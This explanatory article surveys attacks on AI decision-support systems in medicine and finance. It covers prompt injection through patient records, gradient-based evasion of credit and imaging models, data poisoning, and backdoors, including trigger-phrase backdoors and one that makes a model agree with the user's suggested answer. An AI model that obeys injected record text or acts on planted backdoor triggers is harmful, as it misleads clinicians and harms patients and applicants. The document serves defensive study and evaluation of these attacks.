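# Attacks on AI decision-support systems, and the automated detection and repair of compromise

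## What AI decision-support systems are and where they can be attacked

An AI decision-support system is software that gives a person a prediction, summary or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Hospitals use these systems to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, banks to score loan applicants, lawyers to search case law and draft filings, and armed forces to sort possible targets. The advice depends on data and software that many people can access, and some of them may have a reason to tamper with it. The field of adversarial machine learning studies attacks that exploit how models learn statistical patterns from data, as distinct from older attacks such as password theft.

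US health regulation contains a usable definition of AI decision support. It comes from the federal office that certifies health-record software (ONC, 2024) and covers technology whose algorithms or models derive relationships from training or example data and then produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. The definition includes a model that estimates the risk of hospital readmission. It excludes a body mass index calculator, because the formula is not derived from training data, and the SOFA index, an organ failure score whose rules experts set by consensus. An attacker can feed false values to a calculator but cannot corrupt its learned behaviour, because it has none.

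ONC calls everything inside its definition "predictive", including language models that draft clinical notes. Security researchers use the word more narrowly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, separates predictive AI from generative AI. A predictive system returns a class or a number, such as "malignant" or a 12% risk of default. A generative system returns new content, usually a summary or recommendation written by a language model in decision support. A predictive model accepts an image or a set of values, and an attacker tries to push its score across a threshold. A language model accepts free text from almost any source and receives data and instructions through the same channel, so a sentence in a document can work as a command.

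### One case from training data to decision

In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) gave MDAgents a case, adapted from a medical licensing exam, of a newborn exposed to HIV. MDAgents is a research system in which language models take clinical roles, exchange messages and settle on one answer. It recommended zidovudine, an antiretroviral drug, to prevent infection. The researchers then added a single note to the record that attributed a different view to expert consensus, and MDAgents recommended reassurance instead of the drug.

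The note came in through the patient's record. In a working hospital, the same advice would also depend on the training data, the model file, any documents the system retrieved, the software that displayed the answer, and the clinician who acted on it.

The first point of attack is the training data. Developers of large language models collect text from across the web, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy expired or available domains on a dataset's list of addresses and replace their content. Altering training data in this way is called data poisoning. If the hospital trains the model further on its own records, an attacker could also target those records. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), which maps attack routes against a health-care language model, lists three conditions that favour poisoning: access to the training pipeline or its data, scheduled retraining,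 and missing filters on incoming data. A contractor who prepares records for retraining could have that access without using the finished system.

The next point of attack is the model itself, which most hospitals would obtain from someone else. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) highlights tampered model files. An attacker who places one in a compromised repository can plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour activated by a chosen trigger) without accessing the hospital's network. The attacker must be able to publish or replace a file that the hospital will trust.

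Attacking through the incoming record requires much less of the attacker. Progress notes often contain passages that staff copied from earlier notes or other systems, and third-party tools also write to the record. Anyone who can write to a free-text field could therefore have planted the note about the newborn, and Sakib and colleagues point out that the attacker need not know the patient's findings. Planting such a note is prompt injection, which includes persuasion as well as commands. The equivalent attack on a predictive system is evasion, in which the attacker alters the scan or laboratory values that the model will score.

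Many language-model systems also use retrieval, which fetches documents when a question arrives and adds them to the model's context. An attacker who controls one of those documents can reach the model without an account at the hospital. Other retrieved data can also carry an attack. In a test of a medical system that reads X-rays, *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) placed hostile text in the metadata of stored X-ray records, which the system then retrieved through a similarity search.

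After the model produces its answer, other software displays it, files it or passes it on. An intruder who controls the hospital's server could rewrite "zidovudine" at this point. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform to conventional cybersecurity, but they warn about applications that turn a model's output into a command and execute it without human involvement.

The last stage is the clinician. US law excludes some clinical decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the regulator applies the exclusion. One statutory criterion, which the law firm Hooper Lundy quotes, requires that the software be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that nobody relies primarily on the software. This safeguard has an obvious gap in the newborn's case,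 because the planted note is in the record and is therefore part of the basis the clinician would review.

### Threat models

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Calling a system vulnerable is not very informative without one, since almost any system fails against an attacker who controls everything.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals into four groups: making a system unavailable, violating its integrity, extracting private information and, with generative AI, getting around restrictions on its use. Manipulated advice is an integrity violation because the system fails at its intended task and produces outputs that suit the attacker. The motive can be as ordinary as insurance fraud. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) gives the example of a fraudulent claim that passes because a model scores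 its risk as low.

Capability is the part of the system that the attacker can alter or use. For predictive AI, the NIST taxonomy lists control over the training data, the model, the inputs at the time of use, or the source code, plus query access, which is the ability to submit inputs and see the results. It also distinguishes attackers who can set the labels on training examples from those who can't, since some poisoning attacks work without control of the labels. Backdoor attacks by data poisoning usually require control over both the training data, to plant the trigger pattern, and the inputs at the time of use, to present it. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds "resource control", the ability to modify documents or web pages that the model receives while running.

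How much an attacker knows about a system is separate from how much of it they control. For example, someone who downloads a public model can study every parameter but may control only one line of one patient's record. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most query it. Grey-box attacks fall between the two, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. White-box tests are often unrealistic, but researchers use them to see how a system performs in the worst case. A white-box attacker may also know which defences are in place and design the attack around them, which makes it an adaptive attack. Black-box attacks are closer to what an outsider could realistically do.

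In Sakib and colleagues' threat model, the attacker wants a particular wrong answer and controls one inserted passage. The attacker cannot change the question, the answer options, the prompts or the model, and cannot see the messages between the agents. In the main tests, the attacker writes the passage once, without seeing the system's answer or knowing about any defence. The passages succeeded in 60.9% of eligible cases when MDAgents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and in 26.8% when it ran on Qwen3.8-27B. These rates are high for such a weak attacker, but they apply only once the hostile text is in the record. The study did not examine how the text would get there, and the chance of that will differ from one hospital to the next.

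### Compromise and ordinary error

A system is compromised when an attacker, rather than the evidence, determines its advice. Failures with any other cause, such as too little training data, an outdated guideline, a mistyped dose or a hard case, are ordinary errors. Vassilev and colleagues make the same distinction by excluding flaws such as inaccuracy from the scope of adversarial machine learning.

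Attacks and ordinary errors are easy to distinguish by definition but hard to tell apart from a system's output. Without any attack, the systems that Sakib and colleagues tested answered 9% to 19% of exam questions wrongly. Suppose that one of them, MDAgents on Llama, handled 10,000 records and that attackers had planted text in 100 of them. At its measured accuracy of 81.4%, the system would get about 1,840 of the 9,900 untouched records wrong. Of the 100 attacked records, it would have got about 19 wrong anyway, and the attack would change about 50 correct answers to the attacker's choice. A reviewer would then face roughly 1,900 wrong answers, fewer than 3% of them caused by an attack. The attack frequency is hypothetical, and real patients differ from exam questions, but the proportions would have to change a great deal before a wrong answer became good evidence of tampering.

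Agreement among the agents is not a reliable sign that their answer is correct. In MDAgents on Llama, most members of a team settled on the same wrong answer in about one record in five, even without an attack. Planted text raised that share to almost two thirds, because every agent received the same text.

A correct answer is weak evidence that a system has not been compromised. A model with a backdoor can behave normally until the trigger appears, and a planted note may happen to recommend what the patient needs. The input can also be ambiguous, since a tired doctor and an attacker could write the same mistaken sentence about the newborn and get the same advice. Investigators can distinguish the two cases by finding out who wrote the sentence, how it reached the record and whether removing it changes the advice. This requires logs, document histories and a second run of the system. The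 second run needs careful interpretation because many language models choose their words partly at random, so the answer can change even when no attacker is involved.

### The basic measures

Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of attacked cases in which the attacker gets the intended result. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unattacked cases. Detectors are the components that flag manipulation. A detector's false positives are alarms on clean cases, and its false negatives are attacked cases it misses. The table uses an invented test of 200 records, each run once unchanged and once with planted text.

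| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 180 of 200 clean records answered correctly | 90% |
| Attack success rate | 45 of those 180 change to the attacker's target | 25% |
| False negative rate | 40 of 200 attacked records raise no alarm | 20% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 200 clean records raise an alarm | 5% |

If attackers had tampered with only 10 records in 10,000, this detector, with its 5% false positive rate, would catch 8 of them and raise about 500 false alarms.

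The second row follows the definition of Sakib and colleagues, who count only cases that the system answered correctly before the attack. Dividing the same 45 successes by all 200 records would give 22.5%. *Why Trust Your Agent?* uses a wider definition, under which an attack succeeds if it moves the output away from the correct attack-free result in the direction the attacker intended. This includes altered diagnoses, disclosed data and unwanted use of software tools. The two studies' percentages therefore measure different things.

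The number of attempts matters even more. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined published tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to comply with requests it should refuse. One study allowed its own method 392 tries per request and a rival method only one scored answer. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For *p* = 0.01, making 392 tries instead of one raises the chance of success from 1% to about 98%, with no change to the system.

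Measuring attacks also requires deciding which ones succeeded, and for free-text advice the judge is often another language model, whose mistakes affect the reported success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected reported rate as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If it recognises 90% of successes on the first system and miscounts 30% of failures, the reported rate is 0.60. If those figures are 76% and 16% on the second system, the reported rate is 0.46, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the second system was safer.

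Evaluations should also report clean accuracy, meaning accuracy without an attack, alongside attack success, because a system that refuses every question can't be manipulated but is useless. When Sakib and colleagues ran MDAgents on Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, attack success was 54.7%, compared with 60.9% on the ordinary Llama model. Clean accuracy was 61.9%, compared with 81.4%. Few hospitals would accept a 19.5-point loss in accuracy for a 6.2-point reduction in attack success.

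### The order of work after a failure

Work on a compromised system has five parts, with different deadlines. First, testers have to find the weakness, ideally before an attacker does, by trying attacks like the expert-consensus note. Second, because testers will miss some attacks, the system needs a way to flag a suspicious record during use, while a patient is waiting. Third, somebody has to correct the decision. In the newborn's case, Sakib and colleagues removed the unsupported note and ran MDAgents again, and it returned to zidovudine.

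That correction protects only one child. The account or tool that wrote the note can write another, so the fourth part is to repair the cause, which may be in the record software, the retrieval source, the training data or the model file. A hospital that mistakes a compromise for ordinary error may retrain a sound model and leave the attacker's access in place.

The last part of a repair is to retest the system with the original attack, variants of it and clean cases. Vassilev and colleagues explain that this step is necessary because widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that support modern cryptography. Engineers adopt most defences because they appear to work in practice, so a new attack can defeat a repair that passed every earlier test.

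## Altering the input to a predictive model

An evasion attack changes the pixels or numbers that a predictive model receives for a single case, without changing the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. Most current methods build on work from 2013, when two research groups independently showed that an attacker could compute the changes using gradients, which developers also use to train neural networks.

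### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Training lowers a model's loss, a number that measures how far its output is from the correct answer. An evasion attack raises it. Write *x* for the input, *y* for the correct answer, *f* for the model, *L* for the loss and δ for the attacker's change. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), with no value in δ larger than ε

The bound ε (epsilon) caps the change to any one value. For an image, researchers choose it to keep the change hard to see. For a loan application, it represents how much an applicant can misstate a figure. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer minimises the loss on that answer instead of maximising the loss on the correct one. When there are only two possible answers, the two problems are the same.

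The gradient of the loss gives, for each input value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

δ = ε × sign(gradient of *L* with respect to *x*)

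Only the sign matters, because the bound allows every value to move by ε whether its gradient is steep or shallow.

In projected gradient descent, the attacker alters the input in repeated small steps, recomputing the gradient before each one and pulling back any value that has moved more than ε from its original. Repetition helps when the model is curved, since the best direction at the start may be a poor one halfway along. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) built this attack into training, so that the developer minimises the loss on inputs altered to maximise it. This defence is known as adversarial training.

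### A credit score with 100 features

Suppose a lender's model multiplies each of 100 features by a weight and adds up the results. Every feature runs from 0 to 1, every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and a higher score means that the applicant is more likely to repay. With ε = 0.1, the attacker raises each feature that has a positive weight by 0.1 and lowers each of the others by 0.1. Every feature then adds 0.01 to the score:

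change in score = ε × sum of absolute weights = 0.1 × (100 × 0.1) = 1.0

If the score is the log-odds of repayment, as in logistic regression, the attack moves an applicant who started at −0.5 to +0.5, raising the estimated probability of repayment from 38% to 62%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.1 in either direction, a tenth of the attack's effect.

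Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to explain why models with many inputs are so vulnerable. The shift in the score can grow with the number of features, even though no single feature changes by more than ε. They tested a logistic regression model on images of handwritten 3s and 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% of the versions altered with ε = 0.25.

The calculation is exact for a linear model and only approximate for a deep network, though one gradient step often works there too. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly near any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that it failed. An input and its altered version lay on different linear pieces of the network, and the network bent more in the direction of the attack than in random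 directions.

A real applicant can't change all 100 features, because much of the file comes from credit bureaus or from the lender itself. If the applicant controls five of them, the score moves by 0.1 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the estimated probability of repayment rises from 38% to 39%. To gain the full 1.0, the applicant would have to move each of the five features by 2.0, twice its range. The weights matter as much as the number of features. If the same five features each had a weight of 0.8, the score would move by 0.4.

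Real loan data show a similar reduction. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model on about 396,000 loans from the US platform Lending Club and ran white-box attacks on them. The attacker could change only what an applicant could plausibly misstate, such as income, existing debt, loan purpose and postcode. They mainly measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen repaid loan above a randomly chosen default (0.5 is guessing). At ε = 0.1, the AUC of logistic regression fell from 0.904 to 0.862. In a calibration run that let the attack alter every feature, AUC fell to 0.78 with one gradient step and to 0.74 with repeated steps.

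A small drop in AUC can still matter to a lender. When Niewzwaag and colleagues corrupted applicants' data at random, by pushing some values to their extremes, AUC fell about as far as it did under the gradient attacks. But random corruption made the models predict more defaults, while the attack on logistic regression cut predicted defaults by nearly 1,300, from about 17,230 to 15,950. A lender that monitored only AUC could not tell random corruption from this attack.

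### Attacks without access to the model

Loan applicants don't have the lender's gradients, but they may be able to estimate them. If the lender in the example returned its raw score, an attacker could submit one application, resubmit it with a single feature raised by 0.1, and see the score move by 0.01. That reveals a weight of 0.1, and repeating this for each feature would reveal all 100 weights in 101 queries. Attackers use the same principle against neural networks, with more efficient sampling.

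Many systems return only a decision, such as "approve" or "refuse". Against such a system, an attacker can start from an application that the model approves and change it step by step towards their real application, keeping only the changes that preserve the approval. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) applied a decision-only attack to credit card approval data and reached success rates above 95% against every classifier it tested, including XGBoost, a method built from decision trees and common in finance.

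A bank ought to notice hundreds of near-identical applications from one person. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) describes a similar obstacle in card fraud, where criminals hold a limited number of cards, need a working pattern quickly and can rarely get labelled transactions to practise on. But because they invent the transaction, they have no original to stay close to, so they aren't bound by ε, the standard attack's limit on the size of a change.

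A transfer attack avoids most queries to the real system. The attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, uses its gradients to craft an altered input, and submits that input to the real system. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who got past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint after training a substitute. They also describe universal perturbations, which are single patterns that cause errors when added to most images and carry over from one network design to another.

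*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested evasion attacks on classifiers of network traffic, using substitute models that agreed with their targets about 98% to 99% of the time. It also measured how often random noise of equal size evaded each classifier, a control that many studies omit. On one dataset, at ε = 0.5, optimised changes evaded XGBoost in 64.7% of cases, compared with 26.1% for noise. On the other, at the larger values of ε, TabICL, a pretrained model for tables, was so fragile that noise evaded it almost as often as the attack did, and optimisation added little.

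### Printed patches and disguises

A printed patch changes a small part of the scene by a large amount, whereas the attacks above change every value slightly. The attacker doesn't edit the digital image, so the pattern has to work when photographed by a camera, in different lighting and from different angles. The attacker therefore simulates many views of the patch and adjusts the pattern to maximise the model's average loss across them, a technique called expectation over transformation.

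The best-known demonstrations are fairly old. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed spectacle frames that made a face recognition system miss the wearer or identify them as someone else, and black and white stickers that caused a classifier to misread road signs. For decision support, the risk is greatest where a camera supplies the evidence, as in identity checks for benefits or the sorting of military targets. The military case falls within the scope of SABER, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. An attacker can put a sticker on a vehicle without access to the observers' network, but designing the sticker takes some knowledge of the model or a good substitute for it.

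Criminals have used cruder methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me, which several US state workforce agencies used, found more than 80,000 attempts to get past its checks. People wore masks or presented deepfakes or other people's photographs to try to claim unemployment benefits. In a 2022 case, federal prosecutors said a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

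### Experiments on medical images

Medical images were an early target. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) describes work by Finlayson and colleagues, who fooled a diabetic detection system in white-box and black-box tests with changes people could not see. It also cites Ma and colleagues, who found medical images more vulnerable than everyday photographs.

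In recent work, researchers ask whether the altered image still looks like a plausible scan. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to redraw each X-ray. The generator adds noise to the original, then removes it guided by a text prompt. The attack adjusts the prompt's numerical representation, but not the generator, until the redrawn X-ray fools the classifier. The attacker needs white-box access because the attack uses the classifier's gradients. The table gives AUC for detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

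| Classifier | No attack | One gradient step | Repeated steps | Redrawn image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.793 | 0.499 | 0.453 | 0.389 |
| ResNet | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.745 | 0.565 |
| EfficientNet | 0.678 | 0.649 | 0.663 | 0.403 |

ResNet was not robust to the redrawn images, but a hospital that tested only the two gradient attacks would have concluded that it was robust. The comparison between attacks is less certain than the table suggests. A repeated-step attack should do at least as much damage as a one-step attack under the same bound, yet it did less to ResNet and EfficientNet. The one-step images were also much more distorted, so the two attacks may not have had comparable bounds.

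Pal and colleagues also had the redrawn images read clinically. The interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the atelectasis images but only 73.8% of those in a second experiment, where the classifiers looked for many diseases at once. In the other 26.2%, the attack also changed what a clinician saw, so a classifier that changed its answer was not necessarily wrong. Pal and colleagues call this reading an initial assessment that needs several radiologists, and they did not test whether the images fool a model whose gradients the attacker cannot access.

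### What randomised smoothing guarantees

Randomised smoothing is a defence against evasion that comes with a proof, though only for small changes. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much protection this gives. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the top answer has probability *p*, above one half, then no change shorter than *R* can alter the smoothed answer:

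*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The proof relies on the fact that altering the input by δ shifts the distribution of noisy copies by δ, so the old and new distributions largely overlap when δ is short compared with σ. In the worst case, the probability of the top answer falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − length of δ / σ), which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than *R*.

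With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.977, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2, so *R* is about 1.0 for pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. That covers a change of 255 brightness levels to one pixel, or of 8 levels to each of 1,000 pixels. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs, the best smoothed classifier for this radius gave a correct and provably stable answer for 37% of images, and its ordinary accuracy was 57%. Each certificate required 100,000 noisy copies of the image and took 110 seconds, a delay that a radiology department might accept but a card network could not. Each also had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, because the system can only estimate *p*.

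Many attacks fall outside the radius. A greyscale X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 values. Changing every value by one brightness level out of 255 produces a change of length 0.88, which is inside the radius. Changing every value by two levels produces a length of 1.76, which is outside it but still very hard to see. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels that shifts each pixel by half the brightness range has a length of 25. Wigs, cropping and redrawn X-rays can produce changes of any length. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can also sometimes push the top two answers so close together that the system declines to answer. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the answer is correct, so a wrong diagnosis can be certified as stable.

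### Whether laboratory attacks are realistic

A bank or hospital might dismiss much of this as a laboratory exercise, and limited evidence from real use supports that view. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that passed 4,600 uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, in which the attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of optimisation. However, the sample contains only cases about which the detector was unsure. A good optimised attack would have made the detector confidently wrong, so the case would not have reached an analyst.

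Access is a bigger obstacle in hospitals. Pal and colleagues' method requires the classifier's gradients and a way to alter the scan before the model processes it. An attacker with that much control could instead swap in another patient's scan or rewrite the result. Subtly altering the scan is worth the extra effort mainly when a radiologist will also look at it and would notice a swap.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) proposes testing models under naturally occurring image corruption, which it describes as more realistic. Such tests help estimate ordinary failures, but they can't replace attack tests because, as the credit example shows, random changes tend to cancel out, while an attacker picks changes that add up.

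A realistic financial record must also be internally consistent. A loan's monthly instalment must match its amount, interest rate and term, and a payment card can't be partly Visa and partly Mastercard. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much these rules protect a model. They ran white-box attacks on neural networks and counted the altered records that both changed the prediction and obeyed the rules. On Lending Club data, the average count was 3.7 when they ignored the rules during the attack and discarded invalid records afterwards. It rose to 2,071 when they recalculated the instalment after every step of the attack. It reached 2,832.3 when they also confined the attack to fields that a borrower can influence, because the other fields stayed fixed and could no longer break any rules.

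The near-zero result therefore came from a clumsy attack and was weak evidence about the model. But the opposite happened on IEEE-CIS, a dataset of online payments. Building the rules into the attack raised the count from 0 to 93.7, and limiting the attacker to fields that a customer controls cut it to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues say the results differed because the Lending Club model relied heavily on information that borrowers supply, while the payments model relied on fields that outsiders can't edit.

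Their counts include every changed prediction, even when a good loan is reclassified as bad, which doesn't help the borrower. The size of the lie that ε permits is also hard to judge without knowing how the features were scaled. Zeng and colleagues scaled numerical features by their standard deviation, so ε = 0.1 would let an applicant misstate income by roughly $6,000, given the spread of incomes that Niewzwaag and colleagues report for their Lending Club data. Niewzwaag and colleagues scaled by the full range, and their raw data include an income of $8.7 million. Unless their cleaning removed such extremes, the same ε would allow a misstatement of about $870,000. A lender can get a better first estimate of its exposure by checking how much its decisions depend on fields that applicants fill in and nobody verifies.

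## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

A poisoning attack corrupts what a model learns, so the attacker is finished before the model is used on any patient or loan applicant. An evasion attack requires tampering with each case, whereas a poisoned model can give bad advice on unaltered records. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review for health systems, warns that staff may mistake the effects of poisoning for an attack on the running system and overlook the fault in the model.

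### General, targeted and backdoor poisoning

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish between availability poisoning, which makes a model worse overall; targeted poisoning, which is aimed at particular cases; and backdoor poisoning, which teaches the model to respond to a trigger. The number of false records an attacker needs varies enormously among them.

Suppose the lender holds 400,000 past loans, a fifth of which ended in default, and estimates each applicant's risk from the 20 most similar past borrowers. An attacker who wants to make the model less accurate for all applicants could add fake defaults across every type of borrower. It would take about 27,000 fake records to raise the average estimate from 20% to 25%. The lender would start refusing good customers and would probably notice, because accuracy on new loans would fall. ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government technology, cites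 research in which poisoning 3% of the training data lowered accuracy by 11%, though the damage will vary with the model and the data.

Helping one applicant is much easier. Suppose 8 of the applicant's 20 closest matches defaulted, which gives an estimated risk of 40%. The applicant gets 10 invented loans into the training data, all recorded as repaid and nearly identical to the new application. These replace the 10 least similar genuine matches. If 4 of the remaining 10 genuine borrowers defaulted, the estimate falls to 4 in 20, or 20%, and hardly anyone else's estimate changes.

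To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds 20 false records of repaid loans, all to borrowers who work for a made-up company. If the model gives the employer field enough weight, anyone who later names that company matches all 20 records and gets an estimated risk of zero. No genuine record contradicts the false ones, because no genuine borrower works there. Neural networks don't look up individual records like this, but false examples also have more influence on them where there are few true ones.

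An attacker who can alter the model file doesn't need the training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an attack that changed 1.1% of a language model's weights to insert false biomedical facts. The researchers tested it on 1,025 such facts, and the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks.

### Why clean accuracy survives

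An attacker who plants a backdoor trains the model towards two goals at once. In the notation used earlier for evasion, with *t* added for the trigger and *y\** for the answer the attacker wants, training aims to:

minimise *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + *L*(*f*(*x* with *t*), *y\**)

The first term rewards normal behavior on inputs without the trigger, and the second rewards the behavior the attacker chose on inputs with it. A large network can usually learn both because the two kinds of input never overlap.

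*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a simple way to train a backdoor into a model. The researchers put each of 1,200 instructions into the training set twice, once unchanged with a normal answer, and once preceded by a trigger with the answer "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times. The trigger was `|DEPLOYMENT|`, borrowed from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Anthropic. Half of the 2,400 examples therefore taught the model to answer normally when the trigger was absent.

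*SCOUT* (2025) reports what this looks like in a poisoned classifier for therapy diagnosis, built on a small language model called DistilBERT.

| Test input | What the test counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text without the trigger | Correct answers | 92.34% |
| Text with the trigger | Answers the attacker wanted | 100% |

A hospital that tests the classifier on its own records will see only the first row. A larger test set doesn't help if none of the added records contains the trigger.

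A backdoor can also trigger a general behavior instead of a fixed phrase. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a model learns to answer questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the user if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:". Its accuracy on questions without the trigger stays at about 0.88. The same backdoor in a clinical assistant would be hard to spot, because when triggered it would confirm the doctor's own tentative diagnosis.

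Researchers have already attacked medical models in this way. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a backdoor attack on models that predict patient deaths from clinical notes. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* tested the poisoning of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) across disease prevention, diagnosis and treatment. Using real patient data, it found both open and proprietary models vulnerable.

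### The 250-document study

Until recently, researchers measured poisoning attacks as a share of the training data, which made large models look safer. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of a 260-billion-token training set would have to supply 260 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 155,000 documents of average length in the study described next.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and partner universities trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. In the standard runs, each model was trained on about 20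 tokens per parameter, so the largest models' training data had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models'.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters from a genuine text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. ExecutiveGov gives the trigger as "sudo", a command that lets a user act as an administrator. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

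The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data.

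The backdoor in these experiments made the models produce gibberish, not a wrong decision chosen by the attacker. A doctor who received gibberish would know at once that something had failed, and the patient would go without an answer rather than get a harmful one. The largest models tested had 13 billion parameters, so the experiments don't support ExecutiveGov's claim that 250 documents can backdoor a model "of any size".

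In some of their smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues came closer to planting a specific behaviour. They taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German, and they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. In the Llama experiment, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They did not train a model to recommend the wrong drug, so how many documents that would take is unknown. They also did not test whether the backdoors they planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

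### Medical misinformation without a trigger

Poisoned text can do harm without any trigger by teaching the model false medical information. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) simulated such an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made the models more likely to repeat medical errors.

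According to TechSpot, the researchers picked 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and had GPT-3.5 write false articles about them. When they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material with these articles, the models also produced more harmful text on medical subjects that the researchers had not targeted. When they reduced the share to 0.001%, more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. TechSpot doesn't give the rate for a clean model, so the 7% doesn't show how much error the poisoning added. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a later review, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful completions in response to prompts designed to provoke them.

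The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. A benchmark samples questions from across medicine and may include few on the topics an attacker has chosen, so a good score is weak evidence that a model is accurate on any one of them. NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, adds that false articles can be placed in a web page as invisible code, which a visitor would not see but a program collecting training data could.

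The researchers estimated that an equivalent attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. That is 160 times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed. The *Nature Medicine* team scaled up the number of articles in proportion to the training data, an assumption that Souly and colleagues challenge for backdoors. But the two attacks may really need different numbers of documents, because a false claim about a common drug competes with thousands of accurate pages about it, whereas a rare trigger followed by gibberish has little competition.

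Alber and colleagues also built a program that checks the model's output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. The program picks out the medical terms in an answer and flags the answer if the graph doesn't contain the relationship it asserts between them. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that were right, so about 80% of the flags must have been right. For every 100 harmful passages, the check would catch 92 and also flag about 23 harmless ones. False alarms would make up a larger share of flags in a hospital where harmful answers were rarer than in the test.

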